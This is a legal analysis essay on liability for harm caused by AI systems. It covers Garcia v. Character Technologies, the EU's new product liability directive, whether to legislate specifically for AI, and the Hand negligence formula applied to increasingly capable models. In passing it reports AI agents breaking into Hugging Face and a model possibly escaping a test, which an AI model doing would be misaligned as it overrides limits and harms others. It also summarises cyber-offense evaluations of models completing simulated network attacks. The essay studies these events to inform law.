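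The court held that the formula was not a product because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and because it was neither tangible property nor similar enough to it. The judges relied on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which counts intangible things as products if people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible property. They classed the formula with "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations", which the *Restatement* excludes.

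*Rodgers* is weak authority for saying that algorithms in general are not products. The opinion does not bind later courts, and Rodgers did not contest the finding about commercial distribution and said little about the definition of a product. With a fuller argument, she might have compared the formula to a landing chart, since a judge consults it for one defined task. Still, a judge made the decision to release. *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), a statement from Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organization behind the tool, reports that the trial court stressed that the tool "merely informs" that decision.

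Courts have differed on whether to treat apps and social media platforms as products. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a person hit by a driver whom Lyft's app had allegedly distracted sued the company, and a Florida trial court held that the app was a product. In 2023, a California state court found Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in the same state compared defects in the functions of social media platforms to defects in tangible property.

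These cases were the background to a May 2025 ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that imitate fictional characters, celebrities and others. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, aged 14, and according to the complaint he became addicted within months. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing services and later licensed the company's technology.

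The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She ruled that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as saying "Uhm".

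The judge let Garcia proceed with claims for strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment, and with a claim that Google had aided and abetted the harm. On negligence, the judge reasoned that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida law usually requires offensive physical contact and the conduct was not directed at Garcia.

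The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. The judge accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model should count as speech.

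In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it had caused Sewell's death. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* overstates the decision, which was one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations. Still, the ruling fits a trend. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers, describes it as extending the design-based reasoning that courts had applied to social media to a standalone AI system. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a more sceptical post on Eric Goldman's blog, says early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

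The ruling's main weakness is the line between the app and the ideas in it. An age check is clearly part of the app. But a chatbot that says "Uhm" is displaying a design choice and an expression at once. The judge also reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". If that is enough, almost anything a chatbot writes could support a claim against its design, because the design produces all of it. A narrower test would require the plaintiff to name a feature that the company could have changed without banning a topic or an opinion. Age checks and reporting tools would pass. (Design claims against social media companies raise a similar problem under Section 230.)

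### What the EU directive covers

The EU's first product liability directive, from 1985, defined a product as "all movables" and added electricity. It did not mention software, so lawyers argued for decades about whether a downloaded program was a movable. The EU's Court of Justice reached the same answer as *Winter* on information in *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

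The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces the old directive, includes software in its definition of a product (Article 4). Its introductory recitals guide interpretation but, unlike the articles, are not binding. Under the recitals, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system is treated as a manufacturer.

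Under the recitals, however, information is still not a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". A chatbot is therefore a product, but its output might be mere information. A court could still find the chatbot defective under Article 7, which bases defectiveness on the safety that people are entitled to expect and takes account of a product's ability to keep learning. The recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes. A court could reasonably treat a dangerous answer as evidence that the software is unsafe, but one that followed the horseradish case could reach the opposite result.

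The directive compensates only people, not companies. Article 6 covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Under Article 15, no contract can exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person, so a clause like Timberline's would not block an injury claim. Mortenson would still get nothing, because it was a company and had lost only money. Because the directive does not cover financial loss alone, a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault when the agent injures someone but not when it loses their savings, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

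Free and open-source software is exempt under Article 2 if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model is therefore not liable for its defects, and a manufacturer that builds the model into a commercial product is solely liable for them. The exemption does not apply if the supplier charges a price, or takes personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian software maker's guide for small firms, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify. That caution seems sensible, and would apply equally to a developer that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. The recitals describe open-source software as openly shared source code, which leaves some doubt about whether the exemption covers a developer that publishes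 a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) but keeps its training code private.

### Control after the sale

The 1985 directive let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product into circulation. This was fair to a kettle maker, who could do nothing once the kettle had left the factory, but a software company can change its product every week after release.

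Article 11 of the European Union's new directive keeps the old defence for defects that arise after a product is placed on the market, but removes it where the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Article 4 defines control to include the ability to supply updates. A developer that runs its model in the cloud therefore remains responsible for what it changes. A developer that publishes a model for download may be unable to update the copies, and could then use the defence for later defects. The rule continues to work as products change because the manufacturer's responsibility for later defects lasts as long as its control.

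According to its recitals, the directive does not create a duty to supply updates, but a company can be liable for harm that a necessary safety update would have prevented. In effect, a company may stop supporting an old model but has to pay if the model becomes dangerous while the company could still fix it. The company can avoid liability if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

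The directive treats some changes as so large that they create a new product. Product safety law may already define such a "substantial modification". Where it doesn't, Article 4 has two conditions:

- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer did not foresee this in its initial risk assessment.
- The change creates a new hazard, alters the nature of an existing one or increases the level of risk.

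The recitals apply this to updates and to an AI system's continuous learning. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer under Article 8. This could include a business that retrains another developer's model to do a riskier job. The business can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This may be hard to prove for a retrained model, because training can change behaviour well beyond the intended task.

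### Proving a defect in a system nobody can read

An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. With an AI system, most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. Article 9 lets a claimant who has made a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form.

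Article 10 allows several presumptions, which the defendant can rebut. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It presumes causation if a proven defect typically causes the kind of damage that occurred. Where technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. According to the recitals, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works or why its characteristics make the case hard to prove.

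These presumptions may matter more in practice than the definition of a product. Garcia could name missing features because anyone who opened the app could see they were missing. A person harmed by a flaw in a model's training could not point to anything so visible. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions. The request is understandable because the recitals list machine learning as an example of complex technology, so courts might relax the standard of proof in nearly every AI case.

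A manufacturer can also use the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), which requires it to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whether or not the manufacturer had it.

The wording is ambiguous because the relevant time is when the manufacturer placed the product on the market "or" the period in which it controlled the product. Suppose nobody could have found a flaw in 2026, but a new testing method reveals it in 2028, while the developer is still running the model. The developer would prefer the 2026 date. A recital mentions only the period of control, which points to 2028 and makes more sense, because by then the developer could have fixed the flaw. The article should have been as clear as the recital.

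It is also unclear what an AI developer would have to show to use the defence. Most developers know that models sometimes behave unexpectedly, even if they cannot predict a particular failure. The defence will rarely help them if general awareness of the risk is enough to defeat it. If it fails only when the developer could have discovered the specific failure in advance, it could cover much of what goes wrong.

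### National laws and the withdrawn AI directive

Member states had until December 9, 2026, to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8. As of December 4, Januschewsky could find no government bill in Austria's parliament.

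Delay matters to an injured person because an individual generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country without a new law, judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows. They can perhaps read a word like "product" to cover software, but it is harder to see how they could remove a defence that the old law plainly grants.

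National laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland will still exclude the development-risk defence, as the directive permits, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold for the presumption in complex cases, which the directive does not expressly allow.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that product liability does not cover. It would have given people suing for negligence access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

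By October 2026, members of the European Parliament were arguing about whether to bring back the AI liability proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability law, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover AI testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI safety law, was already a full rulebook.

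Kokalari's answer addresses prevention but not compensation. The Commission's AI Office can fine a developer under the AI Act, according to an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), but a fine does not pay the victim. Over the summer, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new product liability directive would not help Hugging Face, because it compensates only natural persons. A developer also has a defence if it never placed the system on the market or put it into service, which may protect it when a model escapes from a test. Victims the directive does not help have to rely on national negligence law, where they may struggle to prove what went wrong inside the developer's system.

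### An update that burns somebody

Suppose a company sells a kitchen assistant that can only answer questions about recipes. In June 2027 an update lets it operate appliances. In September it misinterprets a request and switches on a hob that Marta, a customer in Germany, is cleaning. She burns her hand and loses €12,000 in wages.

If the company launched the assistant on December 15, 2026, the new directive applies. The company will argue that the assistant was safe when sold because it could not yet control a hob. Article 11(2)(b) removes that defence because the defect came from an update within the company's control. Marta still has to prove a defect, but a hob that comes on while she is cleaning it looks like an obvious malfunction, so she can probably rely on the presumption in Article 10. She can also request the assistant's logs.

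Suppose the company launched the assistant in October 2026, when Marta bought it. Under Article 21, the 1985 directive continues to apply to products placed on the market before December 9. Marta would have to argue that software was a product under the old law, and the company could still use the defence that the defect arose after launch. She would probably lose unless the June update was a substantial modification. In that case, the recitals treat the updated assistant as a new product from June 2027, which should bring it under the new directive.

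| Where and when the company first sold the assistant | What decides Marta's claim | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| EU, December 15, 2026 | Article 11(2)(b), which removes the later-defect defence for updates | She wins |
| EU, October 2026, and the update is a substantial modification | Article 4(18), which defines substantial modification | She probably wins |
| EU, October 2026, and the update is an ordinary one | Article 21, which keeps the 1985 directive in force for older products | She probably loses |
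| Florida, either date | Whether the update counts as a product that was defective when supplied | Uncertain, with a good claim in negligence |

In the October case, operating a hob clearly changes the assistant's purpose and creates a new hazard. But if, in its 2026 risk assessment, the company had already foreseen adding this ability, the update might not count as a substantial modification, and the old law would protect the company. A developer that planned the dangerous feature could therefore be better off than one that thought of it later.

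The original text applied the new directive to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026" and the old one to products placed on the market before that date, so neither covered a product launched on December 9. Reed Smith notes that a corrigendum, or official correction, changed the wording to "after 8 December".

In Florida, no statute would settle the matter. Marta could cite *Garcia* to argue that the assistant is a product, and her position would be stronger than Garcia's because switching on a hob doesn't express an idea. American law generally requires the product to have been defective when sold, so she would have to argue that the 2027 update was itself a product. If that failed, she could sue for negligence, since the company created a foreseeable risk and could have made the assistant ask before heating anything.

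The result is less certain everywhere if the assistant only tells Marta, wrongly, that the hob is cold. In Europe the company would argue that the statement is information, and in Florida that it is an idea within the app. Neither argument should succeed if the assistant was reporting a temperature from the hob's own sensor, because it was then acting as a gauge. Both are stronger if it was repeating general advice about how long hobs take to cool.

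A drafter could fix the October case by adding one sentence to the transitional article, saying that the law in force on the date of an update applies to harm caused by any capability the update added, whether or not the developer had planned it. This would not be unfair to developers, who can read the new law before deciding to release the update.

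## Choosing between general law and a statute written for AI

Marta's claim over the kitchen assistant would depend on a new directive in Germany and largely on judge-made law in Florida. A legislature has to choose between these approaches before drafting. It could leave AI to the general law of negligence, defamation, fraud and defective products. Or it could pass a statute, either worded broadly enough to cover future technology or written for AI as it exists now, with the expectation of revising it often.

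### The case for leaving AI to the courts

The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues for general law in *Law Proofing the Future*. He thinks new technology mostly causes familiar harms by new means, and that courts can usually deal with those harms without new legislation. In one of his examples, early elevators, judges asked whether the owner had used due diligence to make the elevator reasonably safe, much as they would have for any other machine. Legislatures then added detailed rules. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m. Crootof and Ard cite a New York law, still in force when they wrote in 2021, that requires a seat for the elevator operator. These rules aged badly, but passengers would not necessarily have been safer if legislatures had left the regulation of ropes and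 brakes to the courts.

Existing defamation law can apply to a chatbot's statements. It requires that the defendant published a false statement and was at fault, but it has never required that a person composed the words. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone company faced liability for libel because its directory misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, a company could be liable for a chatbot's false accusation if it designed the system carelessly or kept publishing the claim after learning of it.

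Accidents can be harder. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there, and nobody can tell whether the code, the training data or the sensors caused it. Dickinson writes that a court could leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance, or impose strict liability, as courts do for manufacturing defects. It could also presume carelessness, because such accidents do not normally happen without it, and make the company prove otherwise. In litigation over Toyotas that accelerated suddenly, a federal judge let the case proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the precise software bug.

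Dickinson does not choose among these options and thinks there may be room for several. But the options put the same loss on different people. Until the courts in a state settle on one, neither the carmaker nor the pedestrian knows who should insure against the loss.

Much of Dickinson's case against legislation is that legislators know too little. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among many people. To write good rules for self-driving cars, legislators would need to understand the sensors, local roads, weather and how much risk people in each place will accept. Scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for us after a century of research, so Dickinson doubts that anyone can write wise laws for generative AI today. Judges lack most of this knowledge too, and a negligence case still requires someone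 to decide which precautions were worth taking. But judges can examine an actual accident, and a mistaken ruling usually affects fewer people at first than a mistaken statute.

Industry influence is another worry. In 2018, California's legislature hurriedly passed a privacy act to head off a privacy ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer. The act relied partly on language from lobbyists, and large companies could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones. Dickinson also mentions that the small network Bluesky stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required social media platforms to verify their users' ages. He accepts that the California act expanded users' rights, but he is concerned about who shapes such laws.

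Dickinson expects revision, the usual remedy for a flawed statute, to come too slowly. American agencies have to complete so many analyses and prepare for so many lawsuits that they often avoid updating their rules, a problem administrative lawyers call ossification. Dickinson also warns that officials enforce laws selectively, though this matters less for liability rules because injured people usually bring those claims themselves.

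He prefers to allow innovation by default and let the law respond once somebody has suffered harm. This suits harms that a company can afford to pay for afterwards, but it suits a disaster much less well, because a developer bankrupted by it cannot compensate the victims.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Dickinson's main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking. Congress passed it in 1986 to catch "the technologically sophisticated criminal who breaks into computerized data files", and at first it mainly protected government systems. A 1996 amendment extended it to any computer used in interstate commerce, which came to include every machine on the internet. The Act also covers people who exceed their "authorized access". Offenders can go to prison, and victims can sue for damages.

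By the 2000s nearly every office worker used a computer under an employer's policy. On a broad reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a worker who checked personal email when the policy forbade it had broken a federal hacking law. Companies began to use the Act in ordinary business disputes, and appeals courts disagreed for years about whether they could.

The Supreme Court settled what it means to exceed authorized access to a computer in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had permission to use a licence-plate database for work but searched it for personal reasons. The Court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed their authorized access only if they obtain information that is off limits to them, not if they misuse information they are allowed to see.

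The Act's history, which Dickinson presents as a warning against statutes aimed at a particular technology, counts at least as heavily against broad wording. The Act's key words, "access" and "authorization", describe no particular machine, and they caused trouble when combined with an amendment that covered almost every computer. If the Act had listed the government systems of 1986, it would have become obsolete, but it would also not have reached office workers. The history also counts against relying on judges to repair a statute, since they took 35 years to settle what the Act meant.

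General law could overreach in the same way. According to Crootof and Ard, courts applied an old rule against interfering with other people's belongings to spam e-mail, but also to useful programs that collect information from websites.

### What neutral wording can mean

Technology-neutral wording is a matter of degree. Crootof and Ard compare four increasingly broad park rules: bans on AK-47s, on guns, on weapons, and on any activity that might hurt others. A broader rule is more likely to cover a new weapon, but it is harder to tell whether it also covers a frisbee. Neutrality is also separate from the choice between rules and standards. A night-time noise limit of 50 decibels is a precise rule that names no technology, while a duty to be courteous with a leaf blower is a vague standard that names one.

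A drafter who wants neutrality might mean at least three different things:

- Naming a function, such as carrying somebody else's message.
- Naming a harm, such as physical injury, whatever caused it.
- Treating rivals alike, so that a human travel agent and an AI one face the same liability for the same mistake.

These aims can conflict. In the dispute over Aereo's rented antennas, *Aereo, Copyright, Technological neutrality, function v. effect* points out that neutrality supported both sides, since the service was a video recorder judged by how it worked and a retransmission service judged by its effect. An appeals judge who took the second view called the technology "a sham". Litigants also choose whichever meaning suits them. Duke University Libraries observed that publishers had appealed to neutrality when they sued Georgia State University over electronic course readings. When neutrality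 seemed to favour Aereo, those arguing for rights holders said the law should treat every new technology differently.

Neutral wording lets legislators agree on a broad aim while disagreeing about its details, and leaves companies free to look for better ways to meet that aim. Rwanda's drone regulations, for example, set a safety threshold and let manufacturers decide how to reach it.

Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, argues that such wording also extends old policies to technologies nobody has considered. He discusses the US copyright law of 1976, which covers works in any medium "now known or later developed". Part of the objection, as Linford (2016) explains in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, is that Congress can foresee improvements to existing technology but not entirely new kinds, much as a farmer might imagine a sharper plough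 but not a combustion engine. It therefore cannot know whether applying the old policy to a new kind of technology will do more good than harm. The owners of a protected right may not know either. The film industry fought the home video recorder and later earned a significant part of its income from videocassettes.

Greenberg adds that broad wording makes it unclear what a law covers, and that Congress doesn't clarify it because it thinks a technology-neutral law needs no updating. Judges then resolve the uncertainty in different ways. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all helped people download music without paying, yet courts held them liable on different grounds. Neutral wording can also protect established businesses by applying rules made for them to their competitors.

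His alternative is to list categories of technology and let an agency decide whether a new technology is equivalent to one of them. Most new technologies outside the list would be subject to a fee that the agency sets. Linford accepts much of the criticism but doubts that this alternative would fix the problem, because a list of categories has several unclear boundaries instead of one and rights holders would have to wait for the agency. This reply is persuasive for copyright, where almost any drafting leaves doubtful cases.

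Among liability rules, Greenberg's objection is much stronger against an immunity than against a duty of care. A court applying a duty of reasonable care can consider what a new machine does and how dangerous it is, whereas a broad immunity ends the case before anyone examines those facts. An immunity can be invoked far from its original subject, as when Airbnb cited Section 230 against restrictions on short-term rentals, which have little to do with speech.

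### Writing for one technology

A statute that names its technology is usually clearer, and a drafter can fit it to a particular danger. It can also stop applying when the technology changes, even if no one repeals it. Crootof and Ard quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm's point that a law governing only telephones will not govern the internet. Ohm counts this as a benefit because lawmakers then have to reconsider the issue, but whether it is one depends on what happens in the meantime. If an immunity lapses, ordinary negligence law takes over, but if a duty to compensate lapses, victims may get nothing.

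A single technology is hard to define well in a statute. In *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (2025), the legal scholar Ryan Calo told Justin Hendrix about a failed attempt in Nevada. Google had asked the state for a law allowing its driverless car. The state's definition covered any computer that did what a driver would otherwise do. That worked for Google, but luxury carmakers realized that it also covered cars that parked themselves or kept to their lane. The carmakers would have needed special licence plates and a $10 million bond. Nevada repealed the law within a year and started again.

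Calo blames lawmakers' habit of treating whichever product is in front of them as the only possible version. At a US Senate hearing on police drones, a small quadcopter that could fly for 15 minutes sat on the table throughout, although the senators' real concern was aerial surveillance in general. His method for avoiding this has four steps:

1. Define the technology, separating what is new and essential from features that could easily have been different.
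2. Work out how it might affect users, bystanders and institutions.
3. Compare the law with a stated goal, such as restoring the protection people had before.
4. Consider who has the power to change the law, and choose among the realistic options.

The ability to take many steps without approval is close to essential to an AI agent, while the chat window is incidental. Dickinson would object that nobody can carry out the second step reliably. That is fair for long-range forecasts, but Nevada could have avoided its mistake by asking other carmakers what their cars already did.

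Nevada's quick correction is encouraging, but it came because the cost would have fallen on large companies with lawyers. Crootof and Ard warn that the ability to organize affects which mistakes get corrected. The few companies that lose a lot of money under an overly strict law will lobby to change it, but the thousands of people who may be injured under one that is too lenient never meet, so they struggle to organize. In 2013, after intensive lobbying, California created separate rules for companies like Uber, with fewer obligations than taxis had. Frequent revisions may therefore favour the industry.

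### When to reinterpret and when to replace

Crootof and Ard suggest asking what kind of doubt a technology has created. It may be unclear whether a rule applies. A rule may plainly apply but no longer achieve its purpose, which overlaps with Bennett Moses's problems of poor targeting and obsolescence. Or it may be unclear whether a court, a legislature or an agency should decide.

A court can extend an existing rule to a new technology that shares the features that matter to the rule's purpose. If every available comparison leaves out something important, new law is probably necessary. Occasionally an assumption behind a whole body of law stops being true. Much American gun regulation, for example, relies on controlling or recording sales, which does not work if people can print guns at home.

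A drafter should be suspicious of how others put the question, because each side will choose the version that helps it. For example, asking whether a gig worker is an employee or a contractor implies that existing law has the answer, while asking whether the same worker fits either category implies that it does not.

Crootof and Ard also want lawmakers to decide openly whether to allow a technology until somebody proves it harmful or restrict it until somebody proves it safe. Leaving AI to the courts is usually a choice to allow it, and the people AI injures then bear the burden of seeking change.

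### How the three approaches have performed

| Episode | Approach | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| State courts disagreed for nearly fifty years about telegraph companies' printed limits | General law | Relying on courts where people need one nationwide answer |
| The Supreme Court inferred a nationwide limit from the 1910 Act | Statute for named technologies | Naming a technology without settling what happens to state claims |
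| *Stratton Oakmont* penalized Prodigy for moderating | General law | Relying on courts to avoid bad incentives |
| Section 230 reached services that Congress had not considered | Broad wording for anything online | Neutral immunities |
| American courts mostly left software out of product liability | General law | Waiting for the right case |
| The EU's 1985 directive covered "all movables" | Neutral wording | Assuming that broad words will settle new questions |
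| The EU added software to the definition only in 2024 | Statute naming a technology | Counting on frequent revision |

General law does not consistently favor companies or victims. Some state courts created a new duty when they made telegraph companies pay for mental anguish. In *Lunney*, New York's courts extended the telegraph privilege to a company that could turn customers away.

*Stratton Oakmont* is weaker evidence for legislation than it seems. It was one trial judge's ruling, and *Lunney* suggests that New York's appeals courts might have undone most of the damage by 1999. Online services would have faced the risk of liability until then. Congress removed that risk within about a year, but the immunity it created to do so has now lasted three decades.

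Software is the most serious problem for Dickinson's position. Courts can develop the law only through the cases people bring, and for decades few people had reason to ask a court whether software was a product. The parties in *Garcia* then settled before any appeals court could rule.

Past experience also gives little reason to expect frequent revision, since 39 years passed between the EU's two product liability directives. California's telephone regulator loosened its liability limit in 1970, but it did not need a new statute to do so.

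### Conditions for each choice

General law is the better choice when AI causes a harm that courts already compensate, the victim can find out who was responsible, and no statute stops a court from considering the facts. A delivery robot that breaks a pedestrian's leg meets these conditions. So does a chatbot that falsely says someone was convicted of a crime, as long as courts do not extend Section 230 to it. A special statute might add little in these cases and could take away a claim that the victim already has.

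Technology-neutral legislation makes more sense when the gap is in general law itself. Somebody who cannot see inside a complex product has the same difficulty proving a defect whether the product is a language model or a medical device, so a rule about evidence should cover both. The drafter also needs to understand the reason for the rule well enough to write that reason into it as a condition. Section 230 does this with the word "another", which is the main textual obstacle to protecting what a chatbot makes up itself.

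A statute written for AI is the better choice when the danger comes from a feature that older technologies lack, the drafter can define that feature, and somebody has the power and a reason to revise the statute. If revision depends on the legislature, the drafter should ask who would suffer from a mistake and whether those people could get it corrected as easily as Nevada's carmakers did.

Suppose a small firm's AI agent pays a forged invoice and the firm loses $30,000. Under general law, the firm would probably have to rely on its contract with the developer, which may limit liability to the subscription price. If firms can negotiate that term or find a developer that offers a better one, the legislature has little reason to intervene.

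If they cannot, a neutral statute could require anyone who supplies an automated payment system to take reasonable care against fraud. This would cover the agent's successors. It would also cover standing orders at a bank, but a court could find that those need few precautions. A narrower statute could require every agent built on a language model to ask its user before paying more than $1,000. Developers would know what to do, but fraudsters could send invoices for $999, and an agent built on some other technology would not be covered. Asking would also waste time once agents were better than their users at spotting forgeries.

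The legislature could instead put the general duty in the statute and let a regulator set the $1,000 figure. US copyright law similarly has a broad ban on breaking digital locks but lets people request exemptions in a review every three years. Crootof and Ard count fourteen classes of work that have gained exemptions, but note that many scholars think the process serves the public poorly. A regulator that sets the payment limit should therefore have to reconsider it regularly, even if nobody asks.

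## Setting a standard of care that rises with capability

A general duty to take reasonable care, like the one a legislature might place on payment agents, can require more as models become more capable, without any amendment to the statute, because a court decides what was reasonable in each case by weighing the danger against the burden of reducing it.

### Weighing a precaution against a danger

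The best-known way to set a standard of care that rises with capability comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge in New York Harbor broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore, and a federal appeals court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). Under his test, an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if *B < P × L*.

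Whether a barge needs an attendant aboard depends on the circumstances. That January, wartime traffic had crowded the harbour and crews were constantly moving barges, so accidents were more likely than usual. Hand thought it fair to expect an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, but did not decide whether the same was true at night.

Suppose a company sells a coding agent. The precaution is to test each version for ways criminals could use it to break into networks, and to block the ones the testers find. The figures in this example are invented.

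| Per year | Older model, human testers | New model, human testers | New model, automated testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of testing (*B*) | $3 million | $3 million | $400,000 |
| Chance of a serious break-in (*P*) | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Loss from a break-in (*L*) | $20 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Expected loss (*P × L*) | $20,000 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Does the company owe the precaution? | No | No | Yes |

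The new model can carry out a whole break-in by itself, which makes a break-in both more likely and more damaging. Even so, testing by people would cost twice as much as it saved, so the standard of care requires testing only once other AI tools automate it. The lower price alone would not justify testing the older model, because even $400,000 is far too much to spend on it.

The table assumes that testing prevents every break-in. If testing prevented only a quarter of them, it would save $375,000 a year, and the standard of care would not require the company to test.

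Courts seldom have figures like these. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that the probability and severity of AI risks are both indeterminate, which would leave a court with little to put into the formula. That is a serious problem for unprecedented disasters but a smaller one for break-ins. The court only has to decide whether *P* was greater than *B* divided by *L*, about 1 in 375 here, and experts who disagree about the exact risk may still agree on that.

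Courts judge a company by what it knew or should have known when it acted, not by what the accident later revealed. But a developer that runs its own model keeps acting for as long as the model is available. A test that becomes affordable in March could be due in April, even for a model released in January. (The EU's development-risk defence raises a similar question about dates.)

### Tugs without radios

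Companies often defend themselves by showing that they did what everyone else in their industry did. Judge Learned Hand rejected that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, and other tugs that heard them took shelter. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working receivers, because their owner had not supplied any and the masters' own sets were out of order.

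Only one tug line supplied its crews with radios, so the owner had done no worse than most of its competitors. Judge Learned Hand held it liable anyway, because a receiver was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

A few developers build the most capable AI models. If their usual practice set the standard of care, they could keep it low by all skipping the same test. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but a court can require more. If one developer adopts a safeguard, the others will have a harder time arguing that it is impractical.

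Companies may also argue that users should take the precautions. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* describes two cases in which companies tried to shift responsibility and failed. The German court that ruled against Google's AI summaries rejected the defence that users could check the results themselves. Air Canada lost after arguing that its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

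*The T.J. Hooper* has limits as a precedent because Hand was not requiring tug owners to invent anything. Shops already sold radios, and stations already broadcast forecasts.

### When misuse becomes foreseeable

2026 tests of AI models' hacking ability show how quickly foreseeable misuse can change. The UK AI Security Institute built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

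Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts. The UK AI Security Institute found that it succeeded 73% of the time on narrower expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

A simulation doesn't provide a value of *P* for a real company. But a developer that dismissed the risk of expert-level hacking in early 2025 could not reasonably have continued to do so after these results.

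Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump between two OpenAI models on tests involving real software and hardware. Success on the easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on the hard ones from 17% to 39%, though neither model solved any in the top category. If a court had correctly ruled that light screening was enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, that ruling would be a poor guide to the care OpenAI owed for GPT-6 Astra.

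Forecasts have gone out of date almost as quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months, but by February its estimate was 4.7 months. A drafter using the first figure would have expected task length to grow about 2.8 times in a year, while the second implies growth of nearly six times.

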